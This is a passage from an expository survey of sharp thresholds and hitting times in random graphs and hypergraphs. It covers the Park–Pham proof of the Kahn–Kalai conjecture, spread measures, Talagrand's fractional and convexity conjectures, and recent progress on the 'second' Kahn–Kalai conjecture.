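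Kahn (2020), in *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem*, then proved that a perfect matching almost surely appears when the last isolated vertex disappears. The proof starts from the complete hypergraph, which has an enormous number of perfect matchings, and deletes hyperedges in random order. When m hyperedges remain, a typical one belongs to a fraction n/(rm) of the remaining perfect matchings, and deleting it destroys those matchings. Most of the proof shows that no hyperedge belongs to far more than this fraction, so the number of matchings stays close to its expected value.

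At the hitting time, the hypergraph therefore has a great many perfect matchings, at least

(e^(−(r−1))·ln n)^(n/r)

up to a factor e^(o(n)). For r = 3 and a million vertices, the main term is about 10^90,000. One step earlier the number was zero, because one vertex was still isolated. The number of perfect matchings therefore jumps, although the largest matching grows by only one hyperedge.

*The hitting time of clique factors* (Heckel, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) studies clique factors in ordinary graphs. A clique factor divides all the vertices into disjoint cliques of r vertices, so the local obstacle is a vertex that belongs to no r-clique. The paper proves that, for r ≥ 3 and n divisible by r, a clique factor almost surely appears when the last such vertex joins an r-clique.

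Their proof transfers Kahn's theorem from hypergraphs to graphs. Oliver Riordan and Annika Heckel had earlier constructed a random graph and a random hypergraph together so that every hyperedge almost surely has a matching clique in the graph. This located the threshold but did not match hitting times, and Kahn had written that there "seems little chance of anything analogous". One difficulty is that the graph also contains cliques with no matching hyperedge. Another is that two cliques sharing an edge can appear at the same step, while hyperedges always arrive one at a time. Heckel and colleagues showed that the extra cliques almost surely avoid the vertices that might be covered last, and that the few hyperedges affected by overlaps can be removed without changing the hitting time. *The hitting time of nice factors* (2024) extends the result from cliques to a wider family of small graphs.

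León and Liu proved a similar theorem for loose Hamilton cycles, which are cycles of triples in which each triple shares one vertex with the next. Half the vertices in such a cycle belong to only one triple. A loose Hamilton cycle can therefore appear as soon as the last isolated vertex disappears, even if some vertices still belong to only one triple. They also report that a large language model formalised the general version, for hyperedges of any fixed size, in the proof-checking system Lean 4.

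Some structures that cover every vertex have no local obstacle of this kind. León and Liu report that if consecutive triples in the cycle must share two vertices, the sharp threshold is at p = e/n, where e is 2.718…. At that threshold, each vertex belongs to about en/2 triples, or 1.4 million in a hypergraph with a million vertices, so isolated vertices disappear at a much smaller p. The expected number of such cycles is roughly (np/e)^n, and the threshold is where this number changes from tiny to huge.

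### When some edges are unavailable

The theorems for ordinary graphs assume that every pair of vertices can gain an edge. *Graphon hitting times* (Gacitúa Fuentes, Kiwi and Pavez-Signé, 2026) gives an example where this assumption matters. Two cliques are joined by a single edge, and all the edges are revealed in random order. With half a million vertices in each clique, the last isolated vertex disappears after about 0.003% of the edges have been revealed. But the graph cannot be connected until the linking edge appears, and that edge is equally likely to come at any position in the order.

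Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that exclude such bottlenecks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting time for Hamilton cycles in pseudorandom graphs*, proved the theorem on Hamilton cycles for graphs in which every vertex has d possible edges and these are spread almost as evenly as in a random graph. They measure the spread by λ, the largest absolute value among the adjacency matrix's eigenvalues other than d, and require d/λ to exceed a fixed constant. *On the hitting time of Hamiltonicity in bipartite Dirac graphs* treats graphs with two groups of n vertices and possible edges only between the groups. The theorem holds for these graphs if every vertex has possible edges to slightly more than half of the other group.

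Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues allow vertices of different types, with an edge probability for each pair of types. They draw a graph from this model and reveal its edges in random order. If the types cannot be split into two groups with no edges between them, and types with very low expected degrees are rare enough, the graph almost surely becomes connected when its last isolated vertex disappears.

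The least connected types of vertex determine when the graph becomes connected. If vertices have edges to a fraction w of the others on average, and the least connected types have edges to a fraction d > 0, the graph becomes connected after about (w/2d)·n ln n edges. With w = 1/2 and d = 1/10, that is five times as many as in the standard process.

### Why these local obstacles give sharp thresholds

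The threshold for connectivity is sharp and the threshold for containing a triangle is coarse, although an isolated vertex is as local a feature as a triangle. Friedgut's theorem links coarse thresholds to the presence of a small graph. A vertex is isolated when all n − 1 of its possible edges are absent, and this number grows with the graph. A graph without isolated vertices has at least n/2 edges, so the presence of a fixed small graph cannot guarantee that a large graph has no isolated vertices.

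The two thresholds differ in width because the expected counts respond differently to p. The numbers of K4s and of isolated vertices are both approximately Poisson near their thresholds, so the probability of containing a K4, or of having no isolated vertices, goes from 10% to 90% when the corresponding expected number changes by a factor of about 22. The expected number of K4s is proportional to p⁶, so p has to rise by about 67%, whatever the size of the graph. The expected number of isolated vertices is approximately n·e^(−pn), so pn only has to rise by ln 22, or about 3.1. Since pn is close to ln n at this threshold, the relative increase in p shrinks as the graph grows.

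Counting pivotal edges leads to the same conclusion. Near the connectivity threshold, an edge whose removal would disconnect the graph is almost always the only edge at some vertex. The expected number of vertices with a single edge is about (ln n + c)·e^(−c), which at p_c is about 10 for a million vertices. Since the graph is connected only half the time at p_c, the expected number of present pivotal edges, p·I(p), is about 5. For K4 this number never exceeds about 2.2. For connectivity it grows like ln n, so the threshold is sharp but the window narrows slowly.

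Properties involving triangles can have coarse or sharp thresholds. The appearance of the first triangle has a coarse threshold, at a mean degree of about 1.6. A triangle factor requires every vertex to be in a triangle, so the expected number of triangles at each vertex, about n²p³/2, must reach roughly ln n. This threshold is sharp, and for a million vertices it falls at a mean degree of just over 300.

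## The expectation threshold and the proof of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture

Counting isolated vertices gives the threshold for connectivity and, with more work, the thresholds for perfect matchings and Hamilton cycles. The extra work is proving that no other obstacle raises the threshold, and each new property needs its own proof. In *Thresholds and expectation thresholds* (2006), Kahn and Kalai conjectured that for every monotone property a suitable expected count gives p_c to within a logarithmic factor. Park and Pham proved this in 2022.

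### Choosing what to count

The K4 with a tail shows how an unsuitable count can mislead. Its expected number of copies is of order n⁵p⁷, which suggests a threshold at n^(−5/7), but it cannot appear before the K4 itself does, at n^(−2/3).

Counting either tailed K4s or K4s gives a valid lower bound on the threshold for a tailed K4. With a million vertices, the chance of finding a tailed K4 is at most the expected number of tailed K4s, which is at most 1/2 up to p = 0.000061. The chance is also at most the expected number of K4s, which is at most 1/2 up to p = 0.000151. The threshold is about 0.000160, so counting K4s gives a much better bound.

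Bollobás's theorem gives the threshold for a fixed graph to appear by counting copies of its densest part. Kahn and Kalai needed a rule for all monotone properties, including those unrelated to graphs.

### Covers

A cover of a monotone property is a family of sets such that every set with the property contains at least one member of the family. The tailed K4s cover the property of containing a tailed K4, and so do the K4s. The cost of a cover at p is the sum of p^|S| over its members S, where |S| is the number of elements in S. This sum is the expected number of members that the random set contains.

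Suppose that, at p, the expected number of a cover's members contained in a random set is at most 1/2. A random set with the property must contain a member of the cover, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most this expected number. The property therefore has probability at most 1/2 at p. The expectation threshold q is the largest p at which some cover meets this condition, so q is never above p_c.

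For connectivity on three vertices, we can check every sensible cover. The expected number of its sets that appear in the random graph is 3p² for the three pairs of edges, 2p for two single edges, and p + p² for one edge together with the pair formed by the other two. The three pairs keep this number at or below 1/2 for the largest p, about 0.408, so q ≈ 0.408. The threshold p_c is 0.5.

The family of all single elements covers every nontrivial property. The expected number of these elements in the random set is Np, so q is always at least 1/(2N). For Hamilton cycles on a million vertices, this lower bound is only about 10^(−12). Using the Hamilton cycles themselves as the cover gives a lower bound of about e/n, or 2.7 × 10^(−6), which is much closer to the true threshold of about 1.7 × 10^(−5).

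One good cover gives a lower bound on p_c. Finding q exactly is much harder, because it requires ruling out every better cover. Park points out that the members of a cover need not even be copies of one graph. A cover of a graph property may treat some vertices differently from others, and the proof of the theorem depends on this freedom.

### The theorem

A set with the property is minimal if removing any element destroys the property. Let ℓ be the size of the largest minimal set, or 2 if that is larger. The Kahn–Kalai theorem, which Perkins calls the Park–Pham theorem, provides an absolute constant K such that

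q ≤ p_c ≤ K·q·log ℓ

for every nontrivial monotone property of the subsets of a finite set. It requires no symmetry, so it applies to hypergraphs, logical formulas and sets of integers as well as to graphs. It also applies at a single size, without a sequence of growing graphs.

The logarithm depends on how many elements it takes to produce the property. A tailed K4 has seven edges for every n, so log ℓ is a constant and p_c has the same order as q. The theorem therefore includes Bollobás's result on fixed graphs. A Hamilton cycle has n edges, so the theorem allows p_c to exceed q by a factor of order log n, and the actual gap is that large. Kahn and Kalai originally conjectured the bound with log N in place of log ℓ. For a Hamilton cycle this only doubles the logarithm, but for a K4 on a million vertices ln N is 27, while ln ℓ is 1.8.

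The theorem locates a threshold to within a logarithmic factor, but it does not show that the threshold is sharp. For example, it locates the K4 threshold up to a constant, although that threshold is coarse, and it is less precise about the threshold for Hamilton cycles, which is sharp. Determining whether a threshold is sharp requires an argument about influences or boosters, or a direct calculation.

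### From a doubtful conjecture to a proof

Kahn and Kalai began with a narrower claim about random graphs that contain a given graph, now known as the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture, and then extended it to all monotone properties. They wrote of the general conjecture that it "would probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is *not* true", but added that it did not seem easy to disprove. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elegant Six-Page Proof Reveals the Emergence of Random Structure*, they spent their effort looking for a counterexample. If true, the conjecture would settle several hard problems, including Shamir's problem on perfect matchings in hypergraphs, which was then open.

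The main difficulty was to find the cover. Kahn and Kalai suggested looking for it through influences, encouraged by Friedgut's theorem, which uses Fourier analysis to find a list of small graphs behind a coarse threshold. They proved that for a monotone property with probability f,

p·I(p) ≥ f·(ln f)/(ln p),

with equality when the property is to contain one fixed set. They then asked whether every property that comes within a factor of order log(1/p) of this minimum has a cheap cover at that p. They also asked whether every property comes that close at some p no more than a factor of order log N below p_c. If both answers were yes, the conjecture would follow. The eventual proof used neither influences nor Fourier analysis.

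Michel Talagrand proposed an easier version of the conjecture in 2010. He replaced the cover with an assignment of nonnegative weights to sets, requiring that the subsets of each set with the property have total weight at least 1. The fractional expectation threshold q_f is the largest p for which some such assignment makes the sum of weight × p^|S| over all sets S at most 1/2. An ordinary cover is the special case in which all weights are 0 or 1, so q_f is at least q.

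The fractional expectation threshold is still a lower bound on p_c. The sum in its definition is the expected total weight of the sets contained in the random set, and the actual total is at least 1 whenever the property holds. If the expected total is at most 1/2, then by Markov's inequality the property has probability at most 1/2.

Weights can improve the lower bound on p_c, as in a vote among 101 people where the property is that at least 51 vote yes. A cover made of single voters needs 51 of them, since otherwise 51 voters outside the cover could all vote yes. Its cost is 51p, which gives a bound of only 0.0098. If each of the 101 voters instead has weight 1/51, any 51 voters have total weight 1, the cost is 101p/51, and the bound rises to 0.25. But an ordinary cover can do just as well if it uses larger sets. Taking all groups of 51 voters gives a bound of 0.26, still below the threshold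 of 0.5.

Weights make finding the optimal assignment a linear programming problem, which has a dual. A solution of the dual is a probability distribution on the sets that have the property, and a random set drawn from it is unlikely to contain any particular small set. Mathematicians call such a distribution spread. It gives an upper bound on q_f, while an upper bound on q is hard to get by searching through covers.

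The method for using spread came from work on a different problem, the sunflower conjecture. A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two have exactly the same elements in common. Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1960 that any large enough family of w-element sets contains a sunflower of r sets, and conjectured that c^w sets are enough, where the constant c depends only on r. For nearly 60 years the best bounds stayed near w^w. Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced this to about (log w)^w in *Improved bounds for the sunflower lemma* (2019). For w = 1,000, ignoring lower-order factors, the bound falls from 10^3000 to about 10^840.

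Their main lemma is that if a family is spread, meaning that no small group of elements belongs to too many of its members, then a random set of elements probably contains a whole member. One can then divide the elements at random into r parts, each of which probably contains a member. These r members are disjoint, so they form a sunflower with an empty common intersection.

Within months, Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, adapted the lemma to thresholds and proved Talagrand's fractional version of the conjecture, p_c ≤ K·q_f·log ℓ. In practice, this already gave most of what people wanted from the conjecture. Using either theorem to bound p_c from above requires an upper bound on q or q_f, and Park reports that in every application up to 2023 this bound came from a spread distribution. All those applications therefore follow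 from the fractional theorem.

The full conjecture still looked difficult, because q has no dual problem to start from. Most people expected to prove it by first proving Talagrand's further conjecture that q_f is at most a constant times q. Kahn told Quanta Magazine that he had thought this was the only way. In March 2022, Park and Pham were working on another of Talagrand's conjectures when they noticed that their method was strong enough to prove the Kahn–Kalai conjecture, and they worked out the proof in one night. The *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* published their paper in 2024.

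### How the proof works

Park and Pham prove a statement about random sets of a fixed size. Suppose that every minimal set of the property has at most ℓ elements, and that for every cover, the sum of p^|S| over its sets S is greater than 1/2. Then a random set of about LpN·log ℓ elements, where L is a large constant, has the property with probability tending to 1 as ℓ grows.

The theorem follows by taking p just above q, where by definition no cover has a total weight that small. A random set that includes each element with probability 2Lp·log ℓ almost always has at least LpN·log ℓ elements. It therefore has the property with probability above 1/2, so p_c is at most a constant times q·log ℓ.

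The proof reveals the random set in rounds, starting with a random set W of w = LpN elements. For each minimal set S, the proof chooses, from the minimal sets inside W ∪ S, one with the fewest elements outside W. Those elements form the minimum fragment T of S. They all belong to S, because W ∪ S has no other elements outside W. Adding T to W completes a minimal set, although not necessarily S.

For example, let the property be that a path joins the vertices a and b, and let S be the path a–u–v–b. Suppose W contains none of the three edges of S but contains the edge from a to v. Then W ∪ S contains the path a–v–b, and the only edge of that path missing from W is the one from v to b. This single edge is the minimum fragment of S. If W already contains a path from a to b, every minimum fragment is empty.

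A fragment is large if it has at least 0.9ℓ elements. Each large fragment is contained in the minimal set it came from, so the large fragments cover all those minimal sets. The next round replaces every other minimal set with its smaller fragment. A cover of these smaller fragments also covers the minimal sets they replaced.

The central lemma is that, averaged over W, the sum of p^|T| over the large fragments T is less than L^(−0.8ℓ). To prove it, we fix a size m of at least 0.9ℓ and count the pairs (W, T) in which T is a fragment with m elements.

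We first choose the union Z = W ∪ T, which has w + m elements, instead of W. Each element beyond the first w multiplies the number of possible sets by at most N/w = 1/(Lp), so there are at most (Lp)^(−m) times as many choices for Z as there are sets of w elements.

Next, we count the choices of T for a given Z. Allowing every m-element subset of Z would give far too many, so we use a minimal set to narrow them down. Z contains at least one minimal set, because T completes one. We pick such a set B by a rule that depends only on Z. Then T must lie inside B. Otherwise B would have fewer than m elements outside W, and since B lies inside W ∪ S, T would not be a minimum fragment. So T is one of at most 2^ℓ subsets of B. Z and T then determine W, which is Z \ T.

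Each fragment of size m costs p^m, so the average cost of all these fragments is at most

p^m × (Lp)^(−m) × 2^ℓ = 2^ℓ/L^m.

The factors of p in the cost and the count cancel. Since m is at least 0.9ℓ, a large constant L makes L^m far larger than 2^ℓ. With L = 1,000 and ℓ = 20, the average cost of the fragments with 18 elements is at most about 10^(−48).

This count is the main simplification over the earlier proof. Frankston and colleagues used the union of W and the whole set S, and they needed spread to limit the number of possible sets S inside that union. They also needed a separate argument for "pathological" unions, which contained too many such sets. Because T is minimal, Park and Pham can limit the choices without assuming spread.

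The second round reveals another random set of about LpN elements and applies the same argument to the remaining fragments, which now have fewer than 0.9ℓ elements each. After i rounds, the upper bound on fragment size is 0.9^i·ℓ. For a Hamilton cycle on a million vertices, where ℓ is a million, this bound falls below 1 after 132 rounds. The logarithm appears in the theorem because the number of rounds is proportional to log ℓ.

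If a fragment remains after the last round, it has fewer than one element, so it is empty. The revealed elements then contain a complete minimal set, and the random set has the property. If no fragment remains, every minimal set led to a large fragment in some round. The large fragments from all the rounds then form a cover of the property.

The sum of p^|S| over the sets S in such a cover is usually small. The early rounds add almost nothing to its expected value, but in the last rounds the fragments have only a few elements, and L^(−0.8ℓ) is no longer tiny when ℓ is close to 1. Park and Pham therefore reveal √(log ℓ) times as many elements in each of the last rounds. There are only about √(log ℓ) of these rounds, so the total number revealed is still of order LpN·log ℓ. The expected sum for the whole cover then tends to 0 as ℓ grows.

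By assumption, every cover has cost greater than 1/2, so the second outcome can occur only when the large fragments have total cost greater than 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most twice their expected cost, which tends to 0. The random set therefore has the property with probability tending to 1, which completes the proof.

### Shorter proofs and a better constant

Filmus (2022), in *Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, gives a version with explicit numbers. Each round reveals every element independently with probability 64q and halves the limit on the size of the remaining sets. If the limit is ℓ before a round, the sets that stay too large cost at most

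2^ℓ/64^(ℓ/2) = 4^(−ℓ)

on average. The limit is a smaller whole number in each round, so the total is at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. This is already below 1/2, so the last rounds need no special treatment. The result is p_c ≤ 256(log₂ ℓ + 1)·q. *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture* (2023) also halves the sizes, and covers random sets in which different elements have different probabilities.

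Tran and Vu (2023), in *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, replace the analysis of many rounds with a one-page induction on ℓ. They show that if the sum of p^|S| over the sets S in every cover is at least 1/2, then at least two thirds of all sets with LpN·log₂(ℓ+1) elements have the property. One round reduces the maximum size from ℓ to at most 0.9ℓ, and applying the induction hypothesis to this smaller size completes the proof.

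Each round loses a little, because a few choices of W are bad and, even for a good W, covering the leftovers that stay large has some cost. Tran and Vu therefore prove a slightly stronger claim. They assume only that every cover costs at least 1/2 − 1/2^(ℓ+2), and conclude that the share of sets with the property is at least 2/3 + 1/2^(ℓ+2). Both margins grow as ℓ shrinks, by more than enough to absorb the losses of one round.

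Their argument also gives a better constant. If each round multiplies the maximum size by δ instead of 0.9, L only has to exceed

2^(1/δ)/log₂(1/δ)

for large ℓ. A δ close to 1 requires too many rounds, and a small δ requires each round to reveal too many elements. The best choice is about 0.49, which gives K ≈ 3.998 with logarithms to base 2. The previous record was 8. Tran and Vu believe that their value is the best this method can give, and they leave the optimal constant as an open problem.

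Even with this constant, the theorem locates the threshold only roughly. For Hamilton cycles on a million vertices, K·log₂ ℓ is about 80, so p_c lies between q and 80q. Since q is at least about e/n, the upper end of this range corresponds to a mean degree of more than 200, while the true threshold is about 17. The range is also too wide to give any information about the threshold window, since general bounds already place every window between p_c/7 and 4p_c, which differ by a factor of only 28.

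### How far apart the two expectation thresholds can be

Park and Pham's proof left open Talagrand's conjecture that q_f is at most a constant times q. But it implies that the two differ by at most a factor of order log ℓ, because q_f is never above p_c.

Improving on this requires turning a system of weights into an ordinary cover without raising the cost too much. Fang and Wang (2026) use random selection for part of this task in *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold*. They select each set independently, with probability at most (N + 2)·ln 2 times its weight. The probabilities ensure that any given set with the property has at most a 1/2^(N+2) chance of containing no selected set. There are at most 2^N sets with the property, so the selected sets cover all of them with probability at least 3/4.

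This selection can multiply the cost by about 0.7N, but halving p divides the cost of a set with s elements by 2^s. Halving p therefore offsets the increase if every weighted set has at least log₂ N elements, and the hard case is when smaller sets carry weight.

Huy Tuan Pham showed that if every weighted set has at most t elements, an ordinary cover exists at a p smaller by a factor of order log t. Together with a sampling argument by Thomas Fischer and Yury Person, this bounds the gap between q and q_f by order log log N. *A dimension-free comparison between expectation thresholds and fractional expectation thresholds* (Park, 2026) replaces log log N with log log(1/q), which does not depend on the number of elements.

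Fang and Wang then proved the bound

q_f ≤ 64·log\*(N + 2)·q,

where log\* is the number of times one must take the logarithm to base 2 before the result is at most 1. This function grows extraordinarily slowly. It equals 5 for the 500 billion possible edges of a graph on a million vertices, and it stays at 5 until N has nearly 20,000 digits. At such sizes, however, the bound is still a factor of 320, so the improvement matters mainly in the limit.

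The AI model GPT-6 developed the two authors' main proof under their guidance, and they checked it themselves. They also report that on October 7, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of Talagrand's full conjecture, which supersedes their bound. If that proof is correct, q and q_f always differ by at most a constant factor, and the fractional theorem of 2019 implies the full Kahn–Kalai theorem.

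## The logarithmic factor and what the Kahn–Kalai theorem leaves open

The Kahn–Kalai theorem places p_c between q and a constant times q·log ℓ, where ℓ is the size of the largest minimal set. Some thresholds lie near the top of this range and others near the bottom, but the theorem alone does not show where a given threshold lies. The threshold for perfect matchings is the simplest example near the top.

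### Perfect matchings and coupon collecting

On n vertices, with n even, there are about √2·(n/e)^(n/2) possible perfect matchings. Each has n/2 edges, so the expected number in G(n,p) is about √2·(pn/e)^(n/2). This number changes from tiny to huge at p = e/n, a mean degree of about 2.7. But every vertex needs an edge, so the threshold is close to (ln n)/n, a mean degree of about 14 for a million vertices.

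In a random graph with a million vertices and a mean degree of 3, the expected number of perfect matchings is about 10^21,400. But about 50,000 vertices are isolated, so the graph almost certainly has no perfect matching. The whole average comes from extremely rare graphs with enormous numbers of perfect matchings. A better cover would not help much, because a cover counts sets of edges that are present, and a vertex is isolated when all n − 1 of its possible edges are absent.

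The logarithm is the same as in the coupon collector's problem. Collecting all n coupons by drawing one at random each time takes about n·ln n draws, although n would be enough if no coupon were repeated. Each random edge covers two vertices, so covering all n vertices takes about (n ln n)/2 edges, although a perfect matching has only n/2 edges. Dubroff (2026), in *Thresholds vs. Expectation Thresholds for Non-Spanning Graphs*, describes an informal rule that p_c has the same order as the lower bound q_f unless the property involves a collecting problem of this kind. He thinks a precise version of the rule would be extremely useful, but nobody has found one.

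The collecting problem also depends on the edges being independent. De Silva and Gao (2026), in *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications*, point out that a random graph in which every vertex has exactly three edges almost surely has a perfect matching. This graph has the same mean degree as the one with 50,000 isolated vertices.

### When the logarithm disappears

The square of a Hamilton cycle joins each vertex to the next two vertices along the cycle, so it has 2n edges. It can be placed in (n−1)!/2 ways, so its expected count is roughly (np²/e)^n, which changes from tiny to huge at p = √(e/n). Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park proved that the threshold has order n^(−1/2), with no logarithmic factor.

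For a million vertices, p = √(e/n) means a mean degree of about 1,650, and each vertex is in about 2,200 triangles on average. The graph meets every requirement that concerns single vertices at a much lower density. For example, when n is divisible by 3, the square of a Hamilton cycle contains a triangle factor, whose threshold includes a power of the logarithm but lies at a mean degree of only about 300.

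In all earlier examples of a graph H whose threshold is much larger than its fractional expectation threshold q_f, H had more than n/2 vertices. Dubroff constructed smaller examples. He starts with a random graph F on t vertices in which every vertex has four edges. For each pair of these vertices, he adds a new vertex joined to both. The resulting graph H has t + t(t−1)/2 vertices, and its q_f is at most a constant times n^(−1/2).

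A random graph contains H only if it has t vertices that form a copy of F, and each pair of these vertices has its own common neighbour outside the set. At p = C/√n, two vertices have about C² common neighbours on average, and they have none with probability about e^(−C²). The roughly t²/2 pairs play the role of coupons, so C² must be at least of order ln t, and the threshold exceeds q_f by a factor of order at least √(ln t).

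For example, if t = 1,000 and C = 2 in a graph with 100 million vertices, H has 500,500 vertices, about half a percent of the total. The expected number of copies of F, counted by their vertex sets, is at most about 10^602. But the chance that all 499,500 pairs in a given set have separate common neighbours is below 10^(−3,900), so the random graph almost surely doesn't contain H. No one yet knows whether a graph with at most n/2 vertices can have a gap of a full logarithm.

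### Spread measures

In practice, people apply the Kahn–Kalai theorem by finding a spread distribution, also called a spread measure. A probability distribution on sets that have the property is σ-spread if, for every set S of elements, a random set drawn from it contains S with probability at most σ^|S|.

The bound on q_f follows from a short calculation. Any weights allowed in its definition give the subsets of T a total of at least 1, so averaging over T gives

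1 ≤ sum over S of weight(S) × P(T contains S) ≤ sum over S of weight(S) × σ^|S|.

The last sum is the total, evaluated at σ, that the definition of q_f limits to 1/2. It is at least 1 for every assignment of weights, so q_f is below σ. The fractional theorem of Frankston and colleagues then gives p_c ≤ K·σ·log ℓ.

Kelly (2026), in *Thresholds for Designs via Spreadness and Refined Absorption*, applies this to perfect matchings between two groups of n vertices. There are n! of them, and (n−s)! contain a given set of s disjoint edges. A uniformly random perfect matching therefore contains these edges with probability

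(n−s)!/n! ≤ (e/n)^s.

If two of the given edges share a vertex, the probability is zero. The uniform distribution is therefore e/n-spread, and the threshold is at most of order (log n)/n. No other distribution on perfect matchings can be σ-spread with σ much smaller than e/n, because at least one of the n! matchings has probability 1/n! or more, so σ^n must be at least 1/n!.

This calculation uses only counting, but it covers every part of the structure as well as the whole. For example, a random copy of the K4 with a tail contains a given K4 with probability about 24/n⁴. Since a K4 has six edges, σ must be at least about 1.7·n^(−2/3). The spread condition therefore gives the right order for the threshold, whereas the expected number of tailed K4s alone would give n^(−5/7), which is too low.

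### What spread recovers, and what it misses

With spread, the upper bound in Shamir's problem on perfect matchings in random hypergraphs takes a few lines. If each hyperedge joins r of the n vertices, Kelly gives a spread of about

(r−1)!·(e/n)^(r−1)

for the uniform distribution on perfect matchings. This implies the upper bound of Johansson, Kahn and Vu, which is of order (log n)/n^(r−1).

The threshold for a given spanning tree with maximum degree below a fixed bound can be derived just as quickly. A uniformly random copy of such a tree is C/n-spread, where C depends only on the degree bound, so the threshold is at most of order (log n)/n. Richard Montgomery had already proved this with a long and difficult argument.

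Montgomery also proved more than the spread method gives. Tran (2026), in *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, notes that at a p of the same order, Montgomery's random graph almost surely contains every spanning tree within the degree bound simultaneously, a property called universality. The Kahn–Kalai theorem treats one tree at a time, and adding up the chances of failure does not extend it to all trees at once. The number of different trees grows exponentially with n, but at a mean degree of C·ln n even the chance of an isolated vertex is about n^(1−C), so the sum would be far greater than 1.

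For some structures, finding a spread distribution is the hard part. A Steiner triple system is a collection of triples of points in which every pair of points lies in exactly one triple. Mathematicians lack good estimates of the number of ways to complete a partial system, so they don't know whether the uniform distribution is spread enough. In 2022 several groups constructed other distributions. Their successive upper bounds on the threshold were n^(−1+o(1)), then (log n)²/n, and finally (log n)/n, which matches the lower bound obtained by considering pairs that lie in no triple.

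When blocks have q points instead of three, and each pair is still in exactly one block, Kelly describes a bound of n^(−(q−6)/2). The conjectured threshold is n^(−(q−2))·log n. For blocks of ten points, these are n^(−2) and n^(−8)·log n, so the known bound is far above the conjectured threshold.

### Talagrand's conjecture

Talagrand conjectured that q_f ≤ L·q for some absolute constant L. Park and Pham note that he observed that even simple cases are hard to prove.

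Fischer and Person (2025) give an equivalent form of the conjecture in *Fractional vs. Expectation Thresholds*. Suppose weights w(S) satisfy Σ w(S)p^|S| = 1. The conjecture then requires a family G of sets such that Σ_{S∈G} (p/L)^|S| ≤ 1 and every set whose subsets have total weight at least 1 contains a member of G. By late 2025, mathematicians had proved this in several special cases.

Fischer and Person added a random case. They choose m random sets of k elements and give each the weight 1/r, so the cover has to handle every set that contains at least r of them. Some of these sets contain at least r/2 pairwise disjoint random sets. The unions of r/2 disjoint random sets cover all of these and add little to the sum that the cover must keep small. In each remaining set, r of the random sets overlap so much that their union has at most kr − r/2 elements. Such overlaps are rare in a random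 choice, so the cover can include these unions and still keep the sum small. For some sizes of union, it can include every set of that size. With high probability, the result holds with L = 4e³, or about 80.

OpenAI claims to prove the general conjecture in the preprint *Integral and fractional expectation thresholds are equivalent*, which Fang and Wang cite with the date September 23, 2026.

Talagrand's discrete convexity conjecture would remove the logarithm in a different way. The conjecture is that there are constants k and L such that, once p exceeds L·q, every family of sets that has probability at least 1 − 1/(2k) contains k sets whose union has the property. For k = 1, this would mean that p_c is at most a constant times q, which is false for perfect matchings. Park notes that the Park–Pham theorem gives the k = 1 statement with an extra factor of log ℓ. With larger k, each set can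 supply elements that the others lack.

Tran reports that Chen Li proved a fractional version in September 2026. Li showed that any σ-spread random set can be constructed together with two ordinary random sets of density σ whose union always contains it. For a random perfect matching between two groups of n vertices, the two sets are random graphs with p = e/n. About 6.6% of the vertices are isolated in each graph, but the graphs depend on each other in a way that leaves no vertex isolated in both. If q and q_f agree up to a constant, Li's result also implies the full discrete convexity conjecture, with k = 2.

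In *A reformulation of the discrete Convexity Conjecture via k-thresholds*, Ascoli, He and colleagues (2026) restate the conjecture using a variant of the threshold that they call the k-threshold. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that, for some fixed k ≥ 2, every monotone property has a k-threshold of at most a constant times q. They prove that k = 2 is enough for several classical properties that require a random graph to contain a given spanning graph.

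### The "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture

The "second" conjecture concerns the property of containing a given graph H, and it replaces q with a simpler lower bound. This bound is the smallest p at which every subgraph of H has an expected count of at least 1/2 in G(n,p), written p_E(H). A cover can use any sets of edges, but p_E uses only the copies of one subgraph at a time, so p_E ≤ q. The conjecture says that, for an absolute constant K and every H with v vertices,

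p_c(H) ≤ K·p_E(H)·log v.

For containment of a given graph, this is stronger than the Kahn–Kalai theorem, and it would be easier to use because one would only have to count subgraphs. Keevash and colleagues had described it as wide open even with a much larger factor in place of the logarithm.

The first general progress came in August 2025. Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2025), in *On the "Second" Kahn-Kalai Conjecture*, proved that q_f is at most of order p_E·(log n)² for every H. Combined with the fractional theorem, this gives

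p_c(H) ≤ K·p_E(H)·log v·(log n)²,

which is two logarithms more than the conjecture allows. They also proved the full conjecture for graphs with p_E(H) below 1/(3n).

They believe that the extra logarithms are unnecessary and that q_f is at most a constant times p_E. This stronger conjecture can be stated without thresholds. If every subgraph of H has an expected count of at least 1 in G(n,q), then, for some absolute constant K, H should contain fewer copies of any graph F than G(n,Kq) contains on average.

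One easy step toward this is to bound the number of copies of F in H that share no edges. Let μ be the expected number of copies of F in G(n,q), and suppose H contains ν such copies. Their union is a subgraph of H, and its expected count is at most (eμ/ν)^ν. If ν were greater than eμ, this would be below 1, which the assumption about H rules out. So H contains at most eμ copies of F that share no edges. The hard part is to bound the number of copies that overlap.

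In a companion paper, Dubroff, Kahn and Park (2025) proved the counting statement for any H when F is a clique, a cycle or a tree of bounded degree. This doesn't prove the conjecture for any particular H, because that would require the counting statement for every subgraph F of H. The three authors first doubted the conjecture but now tend to think it is true.

In September 2026 Tran removed one of the two extra logarithms for every H. With e(H) for the number of edges, his bound is

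p_c(H) ≤ C·p_E(H)·(log 2e(H))².

He divides a random copy of H into layers. If the uniform distribution on copies of H is not spread enough, he picks out a core, the subgraph that appears in a random copy most often relative to what the spread condition allows. The core has less than 1/64 of the edges of H, and once its position is fixed, the remaining edges are spread. He then repeats this on each new core. For a graph with a million edges, this produces at most four layers.

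To bound the probability that a random copy contains t given edges, Tran sums over all the ways these edges can fall into the layers. With L layers there are L^t ways, so the spread grows by a factor of L, which is of order log e(H). The fractional theorem then contributes another logarithmic factor. Tran conjectures that one can add the layers to a random graph one after another with only one logarithmic factor in total, which would prove the second conjecture in full.

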